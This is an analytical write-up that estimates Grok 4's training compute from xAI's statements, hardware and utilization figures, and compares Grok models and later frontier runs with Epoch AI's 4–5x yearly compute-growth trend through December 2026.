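RL utilization = 40% × (1 − rollout's share of the time) × 8/6

| Rollout's share of the time | Where it was measured | RL utilization | Compared with pretraining at 40% |
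|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | *TAILROLL*, lowest | 27% | Two thirds |
| 76% | *TAILROLL*, highest | 13% | About a third |
| 84% | *History Rhymes*, coding model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 8.5% | About a fifth |
| 91% | *History Rhymes*, math model, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 4.8% | About an eighth |
| 95% | *History Rhymes*, answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | 2.7% | About a fifteenth |

The results are somewhat too high, because scoring the answers and copying the parameters also take time.

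Outside analysts usually assume that Grok 4's RL ran at a third to a fifth of pretraining's utilization. By this formula, rollout would have taken 75% to 85% of the time, in the middle of the measured range. Grok 4 writes long answers, so the true ratio could easily be below a fifth. But xAI says it rebuilt much of its RL software for this run, and it may have achieved higher utilization than the teams in these papers.

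In their work on Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% for RL. The geometric means of these ranges are 23% and 10%, so RL would run at a bit less than half the utilization of pretraining. With the 1–10% range for RL in their appendix, it would run at about a seventh. A ratio of a third to a fifth falls between these two estimates.

Pretraining doesn't always reach 40% either. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for its pretraining run, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. For Grok 4, the ratio between the two stages matters more than either percentage, because xAI described its RL relative to pretraining.

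### Readings of "pretraining scale"

If RL used as many operations as pretraining, Grok 4's total is 2 × 3.1e26 = 6.2e26 FLOP. If RL used as many GPU-hours as pretraining but at a third of the utilization, it added 1.0e26 FLOP, for a total of 4.1e26. At a fifth of the utilization, it added 6.2e25, for a total of 3.7e26.

Another estimate uses The Information's report that xAI used ten times as much RL compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. The result depends on Grok 3's RL compute, which xAI hasn't disclosed. If that was 1% of pretraining compute, Grok 4's total is 3.4e26, and if it was 5%, the total is 4.7e26.

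The next table applies these readings to the low end of the hardware range and to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, two other estimates of the pretraining compute. Totals are in units of 1e26 FLOP.

| Reading | Increase over pretraining alone | From 2.0 | From 3.1 | From 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL equals pretraining in operations | 100% | 4.0 | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Equal GPU-hours, a third of the utilization | 33% | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
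| Equal GPU-hours, a fifth of the utilization | 20% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Ten times Grok 3's RL, if that was 5% of pretraining | 50% | 3.0 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Ten times Grok 3's RL, if that was 1% of pretraining | 10% | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 |

Excluding the first row, the totals depend more on the pretraining estimate than on how the RL claims are read. Raising the pretraining estimate from 2.0e26 to 4.6e26 multiplies every total by 2.3, while the totals in the last four rows of any column differ by a factor of less than 1.4.

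Some evidence suggests that the Grok 3 base was small. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that until recently, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which covers RL and the other stages after pretraining. That ratio would put Grok 3's post-training near 1% of its pretraining compute. But Grok 3 had a reasoning version, and early reasoning models were already moving away from that ratio. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 6e23 FLOP of reasoning training, according to an Epoch AI estimate in The Decoder. That is about 17% of the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on.

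If Grok 3 had the same ratio of RL to pretraining compute as DeepSeek, its RL would have used 5.3e25 FLOP, and ten times as much RL would bring Grok 4's total to 8.4e26 FLOP. But xAI didn't have enough chip time to do 5.3e25 FLOP of RL before Grok 3's launch. In the 46 days between the end of pretraining and the launch, the 100,000 chips could have performed only about 3.9e25 FLOP of RL, or 13% of Grok 3's pretraining compute, even at 10% utilization and with no other work. If Grok 3 instead used the same amount of RL as DeepSeek, 6e23 FLOP, the share would be only 0.2%. The comparison with DeepSeek therefore doesn't establish where below 13% the actual share fell.

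### The case for equal GPU-hours

xAI's opening slide showed as much RL as pretraining without a clear unit, and some outside analysts read it as chip time. One argument for their estimates comes from what xAI charges its customers. Grok 4 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists, and Grok 3 had the same prices. A provider's costs depend on the GPU-hours it uses, however few operations the chips perform in them. Reading a customer's input is similar to pretraining, since all the tokens are available at once, and writing the output is similar to rollout. Both take about two operations per active parameter for each token. If output costs five times as much because it ties up the chips for five times as long, it runs at a fifth of the utilization, and so would RL. This gives the 3.7e26 in the table.

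The argument is incomplete because output prices reflect only the generation step of RL. The update step performs most of the operations and is about as efficient as pretraining. If generation runs at 8% utilization and the update at 40%, the eight operations per parameter take twice as long as they would at 40% throughout. RL as a whole would then run at half the utilization of pretraining, and Grok 4's total would be 4.7e26 operations.

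A measurement from an RL run suggests that prices also understate how slow generation is. *PEARL* (2026) studied a model that repeatedly used outside tools and read the results. During one stretch of its rollout, generation produced only 3% of the tokens but took 74% of the time, with reading input making up the rest. Each generated token therefore took about 80 times as long as an input token, far more than the fivefold price gap. The factor of 80 doesn't apply directly to Grok 4, because the model was much smaller and new input constantly interrupted its generation, slowing it down. Prices also include profit and follow what competitors charge. Since these errors push in opposite directions, the measured rollout times are a better basis than prices for assuming a third to a fifth.

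The time between the two launches is a stronger reason to prefer equal GPU-hours. xAI's launch posts for Grok 3 and Grok 4 are 140 days apart, and 200,000 chips can supply 672 million GPU-hours in that time. Matching the 216 million GPU-hours behind the 3.1e26 estimate would take the whole cluster 45 days. In the livestream transcript from Elon Musk Thinking, xAI's Jimmy Ba describes putting all 200,000 GPUs into RL, which is consistent with a run of that length.

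Matching the operations is much harder:

| RL utilization | GPU-hours needed for 3.1e26 FLOP | Days on all 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 435 million | 91 |
| 13% (a third of pretraining's) | 653 million | 136 |
| 10% | 871 million | 181 |
| 8% (a fifth of pretraining's) | 1.09 billion | 227 |

Only the first row leaves much room for xAI's other work. Besides running experiments and tests, xAI was training version seven of its foundation model, which Musk said on the livestream would be finished in a few weeks. Starting RL before Grok 3's launch would have helped a little, and generating in FP8 would have helped more, because the chips read half as many bytes per parameter. Equal operations can't be ruled out, but they would have required unusually efficient RL and most of the cluster for most of five months.

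A tenfold increase in RL compute over Grok 3 also fits better if Grok 4's RL and pretraining used equal GPU-hours rather than equal operations. At a quarter of pretraining's utilization, 216 million GPU-hours yield 7.8e25 FLOP of RL. Grok 3's RL would have been a tenth of that, or 2.5% of its pretraining compute. That would have taken 100,000 chips about nine days, which xAI could easily have fitted in before the launch. If Grok 4's RL and pretraining had used equal operations, Grok 3's RL would have been 10% of its pretraining compute and taken 36 of the 46 available days at 10% utilization.

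A tenfold jump in five months is plausible, since OpenAI had made one slightly faster. It said that its reasoning model o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI takes this to mean the reasoning training alone.

### How many problems the RL would have needed

RL compute can also be converted into a number of generated tokens. If an eighth of Grok 4's 3 trillion parameters are active, each token takes 8 × 3.75e11 = 3e12 FLOP. The 7.8e25 FLOP from the equal GPU-hours reading would then be enough for about 26 trillion tokens, and the equal operations reading would allow 103 trillion. If a quarter of the parameters are active, the token counts halve.

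The model generates this text, so nobody has to collect it, but xAI did need problems for the model to work on. For example, if the model made 64 attempts each time it was given a problem, and each answer was 20,000 tokens long, 26 trillion tokens would mean giving it problems about 20 million times, and 103 trillion would mean about 80 million times. The collection of problems could have been much smaller, because each one can be used many times.

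One of the xAI speakers on the livestream said that scaling up RL had run into a data bottleneck. Training problems have to be hard enough to teach the model something and have answers that can be checked reliably, and the speaker said that hard enough problems become rarer as the model improves. xAI's launch post also describes a "massive data collection effort". A smaller run would have been easier to supply with problems, so the shortage is evidence against equal operations. It is only mild evidence, because the length of the answers and the number of attempts are guesses.

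### Whether Grok 4 reused Grok 3's pretraining

All these totals assume that Grok 4 had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3. The slide shows equal amounts, and Musk stated the same size for both models in remarks transcribed by The Singju Post. Their identical prices also suggest that they are the same size. xAI's launch post credits Grok 3 with the advance in pretraining and doesn't mention a new pretraining run for Grok 4.

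None of this proves that xAI started from the same finished parameters. It may have trained a new model of the same size on better data, which would have taken about 45 days on 200,000 chips at 40% utilization. This wouldn't change Grok 4's total, but it would have left less time for RL, which is another reason to doubt that RL used as many operations as pretraining.

xAI could also have continued training Grok 3's base model on more text before starting RL. Every 10% of extra pretraining would add 3.1e25 FLOP to the total. Musk's "version six" label might refer to an update of this kind, but the slide gives no sign of a large one.

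### Epoch AI's 5e26

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5e26 FLOP, and its separate estimate of the run's cost and energy assumes 246 million H100-hours. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their peak BF16 speed or 29% of their peak FP8 speed. They are more plausible if xAI trained in FP8, as Epoch AI assumes in its estimate for Grok 3.

Both figures are surprisingly close to those for Grok 3. The FLOP total is only about a tenth higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 4.64e26 for Grok 3, and the 246 million GPU-hours are about a quarter more than the 200 million in press reports. If RL had taken as many GPU-hours as pretraining, Grok 4 should have needed at least 400 million. Two equal stages would fit into 246 million only if Grok 3's pretraining took 123 million, and the chips would then have had to run faster than their peak BF16 rate to reach 4.64e26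 FLOP.

Epoch AI scaled its Grok 4 estimate up from Grok 3 but doesn't give the factor in its explanation. A simple guess is that Grok 3's RL used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, in line with Epoch AI's remark about most language models, and that xAI then increased RL compute tenfold. If so, Epoch AI's total for Grok 3 implies 5.05e26 FLOP for Grok 4, very close to Epoch AI's own estimate.

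The hours fit this guess too. If 200 million went to pretraining, the remaining 46 million would cover an RL run of 4.6e25 FLOP at a bit under half of pretraining's operations per hour. Epoch AI may still have reached its figures another way. It rounded the FLOP total to one digit, and with that rounding alone, RL could have used anything from nothing to about a fifth of Grok 3's compute.

Epoch AI's total is higher than the 3.7e26 to 4.1e26 from the equal GPU-hours reading, even though it seems to include less RL, only because its figure for Grok 3 is larger. If that figure and the slide are both right, the total should be 5.6e26 or more.

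The amount of RL affects cost and electricity use much more than it affects the FLOP total. Using as many GPU-hours for RL as for pretraining adds only 20–33% to the FLOP total but doubles the chip time. With 432 million H100-hours instead of 246 million, Epoch AI's method would give a cost of about $860 million, up from $490 million, and electricity use of about 540 gigawatt-hours, up from 310. If the slide is right about chip time, the published cost is probably too low, even if 5e26 FLOP is too high.

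### The 6x gain in efficiency

xAI attributed its sixfold gain in compute efficiency to both infrastructure and algorithms. The size of the gain makes it possible to test what would happen if infrastructure alone were responsible for it.

If the entire gain came from better utilization, RL could have run at 1.7% utilization for Grok 3 and 10% for Grok 4, both of which are believable. With six times as many operations per GPU-hour, xAI could have increased RL operations tenfold using only 1.7 times the GPU-hours. But if Grok 4's RL took 216 million GPU-hours, Grok 3's would have taken 130 million, more than the 110 million that 100,000 chips could provide between the end of pretraining and the launch.

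This conflict disappears if "ten times" referred to GPU-hours. Operations would then have grown up to 60-fold from about 1.3e24 FLOP, which is roughly twice the estimated compute DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning training. The conflict also disappears if much of the 6x came from algorithms, as xAI's wording suggests. For example, a developer can save operations by skipping problems that the model always or never solves, because it learns little from them.

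People who compare models sometimes use "effective compute", which counts such savings as extra operations. It helps predict how capable a model will be, but it's a different quantity from training compute. If RL used as many GPU-hours as pretraining at a quarter of the utilization, counting each RL operation six times would raise the total from 3.9e26 to 7.8e26 FLOP. Published estimates of Grok 4's training compute in FLOP should not include that increase.

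The 6x doesn't explain Musk's claim of "100 times more training than Grok 2" either. If RL and pretraining used equal GPU-hours, even the inflated total would be only 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2. If they used equal numbers of operations, the total would still be less than 100 times that estimate. To reach 100, RL would have to use nearly one and a half times as many actual operations as pretraining, which is more than the slide shows.

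### Testing the claim of 100 times Grok 2

Taken literally, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2 is 3e27 FLOP. At 40% utilization in BF16, 200,000 H100s would need

3e27 / (200,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.40) = 3.8e7 seconds, or about 439 days

Grok 4 came out less than five months after Grok 3. Even after subtracting 3.1e26 FLOP for pretraining, which xAI had already done, the remaining compute would take 394 days at a higher utilization than RL reaches. At 10% utilization, it would take more than four years.

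At any plausible utilization, the cluster could not have supplied the compute that the claim requires. If every chip had run at its full BF16 speed for all 140 days, the total would have been 2.4e27 FLOP, less than the 2.7e27 needed for RL. In FP8, the chips would have needed to average 56% of peak, about double what Epoch AI's figures imply for the whole training run.

A lower estimate of Grok 2's training compute makes little difference. If Grok 2 took 2e25 FLOP, as its released weights suggest, 100 times as much is 2e27 FLOP. Subtracting 2e26 for pretraining would still leave 1.8e27 for RL, or 75% of the cluster's full BF16 capacity over the 140 days.

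Musk's factor of 100 doesn't fit chip time either. Grok 2's estimated compute corresponds to about 21 million H100-hours, so 100 times as much would be 2.1 billion. Grok 3's pretraining and every GPU-hour on Colossus between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4 add up to less than 900 million.

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more. Colossus had about that many, and Musk's claim would require three times as much compute.

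## Comparing both models with the 4–5x yearly trend

Outside estimates put Grok 3 at 2e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP and Grok 4 at roughly 3.7e26 to 6.2e26. Analysts judge whether runs of that size were unusual by comparing them with Epoch AI's finding that the compute of the largest training runs grows 4–5x a year. Grok 3 is about the size that trend implies for a record run in early 2025, and Grok 4 is on the trend or a little below it. By December 2026, the trend was far above any run with an established public estimate.

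### How Epoch AI derived the trend

The 4–5x figure comes from an analysis that Epoch AI published in 2024, using data up to May of that year. Epoch plotted each model's training compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line, and calculated the yearly factor from the slope. The confidence intervals come from how much the slope varied when Epoch refitted the line to many random resamples of the models.

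The answer depends on which models go into the sample:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5–11.8x |
| Running top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Running top ten, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Running top ten, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
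| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4–12.2x |
| Running top ten language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

A model is notable if it has a highly cited paper, a record on a recognized benchmark, historical importance or significant use. The running top ten contains every model that was among the ten largest when it came out. It is the better sample for judging Grok because the full set of notable models includes many that were never meant to be large.

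For the top ten models, a line with a bend around 2018 fits better than a straight one, and growth slows to 4.2x a year after the bend. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth was faster at first because early experiments used little of the available hardware, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters.

The 4.2x rate leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind that used far more compute than anything else of their time. They learned by reinforcement learning (RL), and most of their compute went into simulated games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower since, which lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. Grok 4 raises a milder version of the same problem, because RL made up between a sixth and a half of its compute, depending on how one reads xAI's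 "pretraining scale".

Epoch AI tested the 4–5x yearly trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3e23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4x a year would put the largest model at 1e25 FLOP by March 2023 and 4e25 by December 2023, while 5x would put it at 3e25 and 8e25. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra came out in those months, and Epoch AI estimates that they took 2e25 and 5e25 FLOP. Both models were also in the data that produced the growth rate, which weakens the test. Using only data from before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have chosen a rate between 3x and 7x a year.

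Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020 at 5x a year, the top of the older 4–5x range. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months. A summary of Epoch AI's findings, listed alongside its datasets, gives a 90% confidence interval of 4–6x.

Despite the recent update, the fit may include few models from 2026. According to the same page, compute among the top five models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that growth takes 5.7 years, so a count beginning in January 2020 would end around September 2025. By November 2026, the factor would be about 60,000. The 10,000 is a round number, but the gap suggests that the trend still depends mostly on models from 2025 and earlier.

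### What made training runs grow

The number of chips explains only part of the growth in training compute. For models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6x a year, a little below the 4.2x measured directly, because many models lack at least one of the three figures. Utilization may have added a further 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had an estimate for it.

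Grok 3 reached the trend line mainly by using more and faster chips than GPT-4, with almost none of the increase coming from a longer run. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Josh You of Epoch AI counts an H100 as about three A100s. If xAI used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, it had four times as many chips, each about three times as fast, for about the same length of time, which multiplies compute by about 11 or 12. GPT-4's estimated total implies a utilization of about 31%, so the 40% assumed for Grok 3 brings the factor to nearly 15.

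Other developers have relied more on longer runs, but this source of growth has a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer ones. If current trends continue, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

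After that, the growth would have to come from larger clusters or better use of them. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025. Multiplying this by 1.5 for longer runs and 1.1 for better utilization gives about 4.1x, so training compute could grow faster than cluster performance. Without longer runs, the result is less than 3x.

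Cluster growth has sped up since then, partly because of xAI. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3x a year, since Colossus 1 came online in August 2024. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown at about the same rate since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

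### Where Grok 3 and Grok 4 fall

Extrapolating the trend takes one formula:

expected compute = starting compute × (growth per year)^(years since the start)

GPT-4 is a natural starting point because it was the largest known model when it came out on 14 March 2023. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP. By the time xAI presented Grok 3, 1.93 years later, growth of 4x a year would give 2.1e25 × 4^1.93, or about 3.1e26 FLOP, and growth of 5x would give 4.7e26. Grok 4 followed 2.32 years after GPT-4, and the same growth rates would give 5.2e26 to 8.8e26 FLOP by then.

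Starting the trend line from a different model shifts it. The ranges below are in units of 1e26 FLOP. The low end of each assumes growth of 4x a year, and the high end assumes 5x.

| Starting model | At Grok 3's release | At Grok 4's release | On 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP, May 2020) | 2.1–6.0 | 3.6–11 | 25–110 |
| GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP, March 2023) | 3.1–4.7 | 5.2–8.8 | 37–85 |
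| Gemini Ultra (5e25 FLOP, December 2023) | 2.6–3.5 | 4.5–6.5 | 32–62 |

The choice of growth rate matters more when the trend starts from an earlier model. The difference between 4x and 5x changes the result by a factor of three when it compounds for the more than five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, but only by a factor of 1.4 over the year and a half from Gemini Ultra. However, a later start depends more on the compute estimate for one recent model, and any error in that estimate carries over in full. If Gemini Ultra took 1e26 FLOP, every number in its row would double.

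The two outside estimates for Grok 3 happen to match the two ends of the range projected from GPT-4. The 90-day hardware calculation, 3.1e26, is what 4x yearly growth predicts, and Epoch AI's 4.6e26 is almost exactly what 5x growth predicts. The low end of the hardware range, 2e26, is about a third below the trend projected from GPT-4 but only just below the one projected from GPT-3. Under any of these estimates, Grok 3 was a large run for its time, but the trend predicted runs of about that size or larger.

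Whether Grok 4 kept up with the trend depends on how much compute its RL used. Over the 142 days between the two launches, xAI had to increase total compute by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 to keep pace. RL with as many operations as pretraining would have doubled the total, which is enough, but RL with as many GPU-hours as pretraining would have increased it by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3.

| Estimate for Grok 4 | Total (1e26 FLOP) | Compared with the GPT-4 line (5.2–8.8) | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
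|---|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours, a fifth of the utilization | 3.7 | 30% below | 3.4x |
| Equal GPU-hours, a third of the utilization | 4.1 | 22% below | 3.6x |
| Epoch AI | 5 | 5% below | 3.9x |
| Equal operations | 6.2 | On the line | 4.3x |

Even the lowest of these totals, 3.7e26 FLOP, would have put Grok 4 only about three months behind the slower trend line of 4x a year, which passed that level in April 2025. If Epoch AI's larger figure for Grok 3 is right, RL with equal GPU-hours brings Grok 4 to between 5.6e26 and 6.2e26 FLOP, which is on that line.

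### xAI's tenfold step

xAI's own history looks much steeper than the trend. Grok 3 came out 188 days after Grok 2 with about ten times the compute, and at that pace compute would grow about 88x a year. But Grok 2 started from well below the line. In August 2024, the line from GPT-4 was at 1.5e26 to 2.1e26 FLOP, five to seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 2. Over the next six months, the line itself rose by a factor of 2.0 to 2.3. To reach it, xAI therefore needed an increase of about 10 to 16 times, nearly the same as the 10 to 15 times in reports of the livestream.

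Other late starters have grown in the same way. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth for the largest ones slowed to about 5x a year after they caught up with the biggest AI systems of any kind around 2020. Epoch AI attributes the faster rate to this catching up. A company that begins with small models can increase its compute quickly by buying and connecting chips that already exist. Once it has one of the largest clusters in the world, it can grow only as fast as new chips, buildings and power plants arrive.

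xAI went from perhaps 6,500 working chips for Grok 2 to 100,000 for Grok 3, a factor of about 15. Doing that again within six months would have required 1.5 million H100s by the summer of 2025. The company did eventually build a site of that size, Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million H100-equivalents dates from November 2026, about two years after the first 100,000 chips were running. Fifteenfold growth over two years is a little under 4x a year.

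Grok 4 also rules out a lasting growth rate of 88x a year. At that rate, it would have needed almost six times Grok 3's compute, but xAI's slide showed at most twice as much. By December 2026, a run would need about 1e30 FLOP, which would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about 50 years at 40% utilization.

### Why two models cannot test the growth rate

The errors in the compute estimates are too large to conclude from Grok 3 that the trend held in 2025, or from Grok 4 that it was slowing down. Epoch AI rates even its "Confident" entries as accurate only to within a factor of 3. If Grok 4 took 5e26 FLOP, compute grew 3.9x a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. If that total is off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the rate could be anything from 2.4x to 6.3x. If GPT-4's total is also off by up to a factor of 3 in the opposite direction, the range widens to 1.5x to 10x.

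Even with exact compute totals, the estimated growth rate would depend on which models are compared. Record training runs come at irregular intervals, when someone finishes a new cluster. Grok 3 came out 14 months after Gemini Ultra, the largest model in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, and used six to nine times as much compute. A growth rate measured up to the month before Grok 3's release would have been much lower than one measured up to the month after.

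Epoch AI had the same difficulty with far more data. Its 90% interval for yearly growth is 1.5x to 11.8x for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024. The interval for the largest language models since mid-2020 is narrower, at 3.1x to 7.3x. Extending that growth from GPT-4 to July 2025 still gives a range of 2.9e26 to 2.1e27 FLOP, which includes every plausible estimate for Grok 4 and excludes only Musk's claim of 100 times Grok 2's compute, or 3e27 FLOP.

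### The line in December 2026

If the trend has continued, the largest training run should now be about 3.7e27 to 8.5e27 FLOP, which is 7 to 17 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Yet as of September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, the Epoch AI summary still listed it as the largest known training run.

The summary may be slightly out of date. It also lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest known data center, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's trends page has since listed Colossus 2 as the largest, with more than twice that capacity. Still, no developer appears to have published a larger compute total since Grok 4. If Grok 4 were still the largest run of any kind, frontier compute would have grown only 2.3x a year since GPT-4.

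Larger runs may exist that no one can estimate, because developers now publish less than they did two years ago. Outside guesses for Anthropic's Mythos 5, based on the hardware Anthropic could have used, go up to about 1.3e27 FLOP, but the company has not confirmed them. A run that size would use 2.6 times as much compute as Grok 4 but still fall short of the December line by a factor of about three to six.

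There is better evidence that developers have chosen to train smaller models. In March 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, though it expected its future models to be much bigger (correction quoted in Willison, 2025). That September, Epoch AI wrote that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or under about 6e25 FLOP.

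*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post from 5 December 2026, highlights a new statement from Anthropic that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 1e26 FLOP, and often considerably less. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP would have used a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute and less than a thirtieth of what the trend line predicts.

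The phrase "for the most part" allows for exceptions. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. He thought Opus 5.5 probably used more too. Anthropic's statement is therefore good evidence about the typical frontier model but weak evidence about the largest run, which is the one that matters for the record.

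Epoch AI explains the smaller models by the rise of reasoning techniques in late 2024, which made post-training so effective that a developer could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Applying these techniques to a much larger model would have required more time, experiments and training problems than OpenAI had while preparing GPT-5. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for users. Epoch AI expected the shift to smaller models to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon be a large expense itself.

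### Whether RL, users or slower growth explain the gap

Moving chips from pretraining to RL lowers the FLOP total. If a developer divides its GPU-hours equally between the two stages and RL runs at a quarter of pretraining's utilization, the run performs 62.5% of the operations it would have with pretraining alone. A reduction of this size could explain why Grok 4 is slightly below the trend line in July 2025, but not a gap of 7 to 17 times at the end of 2026.

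Serving users takes a larger share of the chips than it used to. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. But OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled that year, so research still had far more chips at the end of the year than at the start. Most research compute goes to experiments, and a developer could shift more of it to a final training run if it thought the run was worth it.

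Growth in chip supply has slowed, but not enough to prevent larger runs. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If the largest run had grown only 2.5x a year since Grok 4, it would have reached 1.8e27 FLOP by December 2026.

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could already do 23 such runs a month in December 2025. That is about 4.8e26 FLOP a month, nearly enough to train Grok 4. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, about 5% of that.

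The most likely explanation is that developers could have trained models on the trend line but mostly decided that their chips had better uses. Grok 4 probably no longer holds the record for training compute, since at least five companies had enough hardware to beat it and have had more than a year to do so, but it still has the highest established public estimate. I doubt much more that anyone has reached 4e27 FLOP. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of even 1e27 FLOP until 2027.

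### What Colossus 2 could train

xAI's successor SpaceXAI shows how far apart capacity and training runs can be. At the end of 2025, xAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents for all purposes, by Epoch AI's estimate, probably the least of the five leading American developers. OpenAI had 1.7 million. Less than a year later, SpaceXAI owned the largest known AI data center in the world, as Epoch AI lists it. With all 1.5 million H100-equivalents working on one model for 90 days at 40% utilization in BF16, Colossus 2 would perform

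1.5e6 × 7.78e6 × 9.89e14 × 0.40 = 4.6e27 FLOP

This is nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and within the range of the December line. At the 11% utilization in xAI's internal memo, the site would still produce 1.3e27 FLOP.

As with the first Colossus, a company may announce more chips than it can power. Morales (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the company was on course for nearly 1.44 million GPUs but was still building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring them fully online. The 1.44 million figure counts physical chips, and most of the new ones are several times as fast as an H100. If each is worth about 2.5 H100s, the ratio Epoch AI used for the GB200s at Colossus 1, Epoch AI's 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be only about 600,000 chips.

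SpaceXAI has also split its chips among several models. In April 2026, Musk said Colossus 2 was training seven at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The Grok model the company was serving early that year reportedly had 0.5 trillion parameters, a sixth of Grok 4's size.

SpaceXAI then leased part of its capacity to Anthropic, a competitor, and it also rents capacity to Google. If the 325,000 GPUs in the Anthropic agreement include all 230,000 at Colossus 1, the other 95,000 are probably at Colossus 2. Counting each as 2.5 H100s, they would make up about 16% of that site's capacity. The remaining 84% could still produce 3.9e27 FLOP in 90 days, so the leases don't show that the company lacks the chips for a record run. They suggest that in 2026 it valued the rent more than a faster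 or larger run.

### Grok models after Grok 4

SpaceXAI has released several models since Grok 4 without publishing the training compute of any of them. By early December 2026, this was the position:

| Model | Status | What SpaceXAI or Musk has said about its size or training |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Released 8 July 2026 | Trained on tens of thousands of GB300 GPUs |
| Grok 4.6 | Released 12 August 2026 | A longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5 |
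| Grok 4.8 | In beta testing | 2.5 trillion parameters |
| Grok 5 | Not released | 6 trillion parameters announced; a model with 10 trillion also in training |

Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) puts the GPU count for Grok 4.5 at "tens of thousands", which could mean anything from 20,000 to 90,000. Nobody has reported how long the run took. If a GB300 is worth 2.5 H100s, a 90-day run in BF16 at 40% utilization gives 1.5e26 to 6.9e26 FLOP, so Grok 4.5 may have used less compute than Grok 4 or slightly more. It came out almost exactly a year after Grok 4, and 4–5x growth from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 would have meant 2e27 to 2.5e27 FLOP. To reach that, SpaceXAI would have needed close to 90,000 chips for about nine months.

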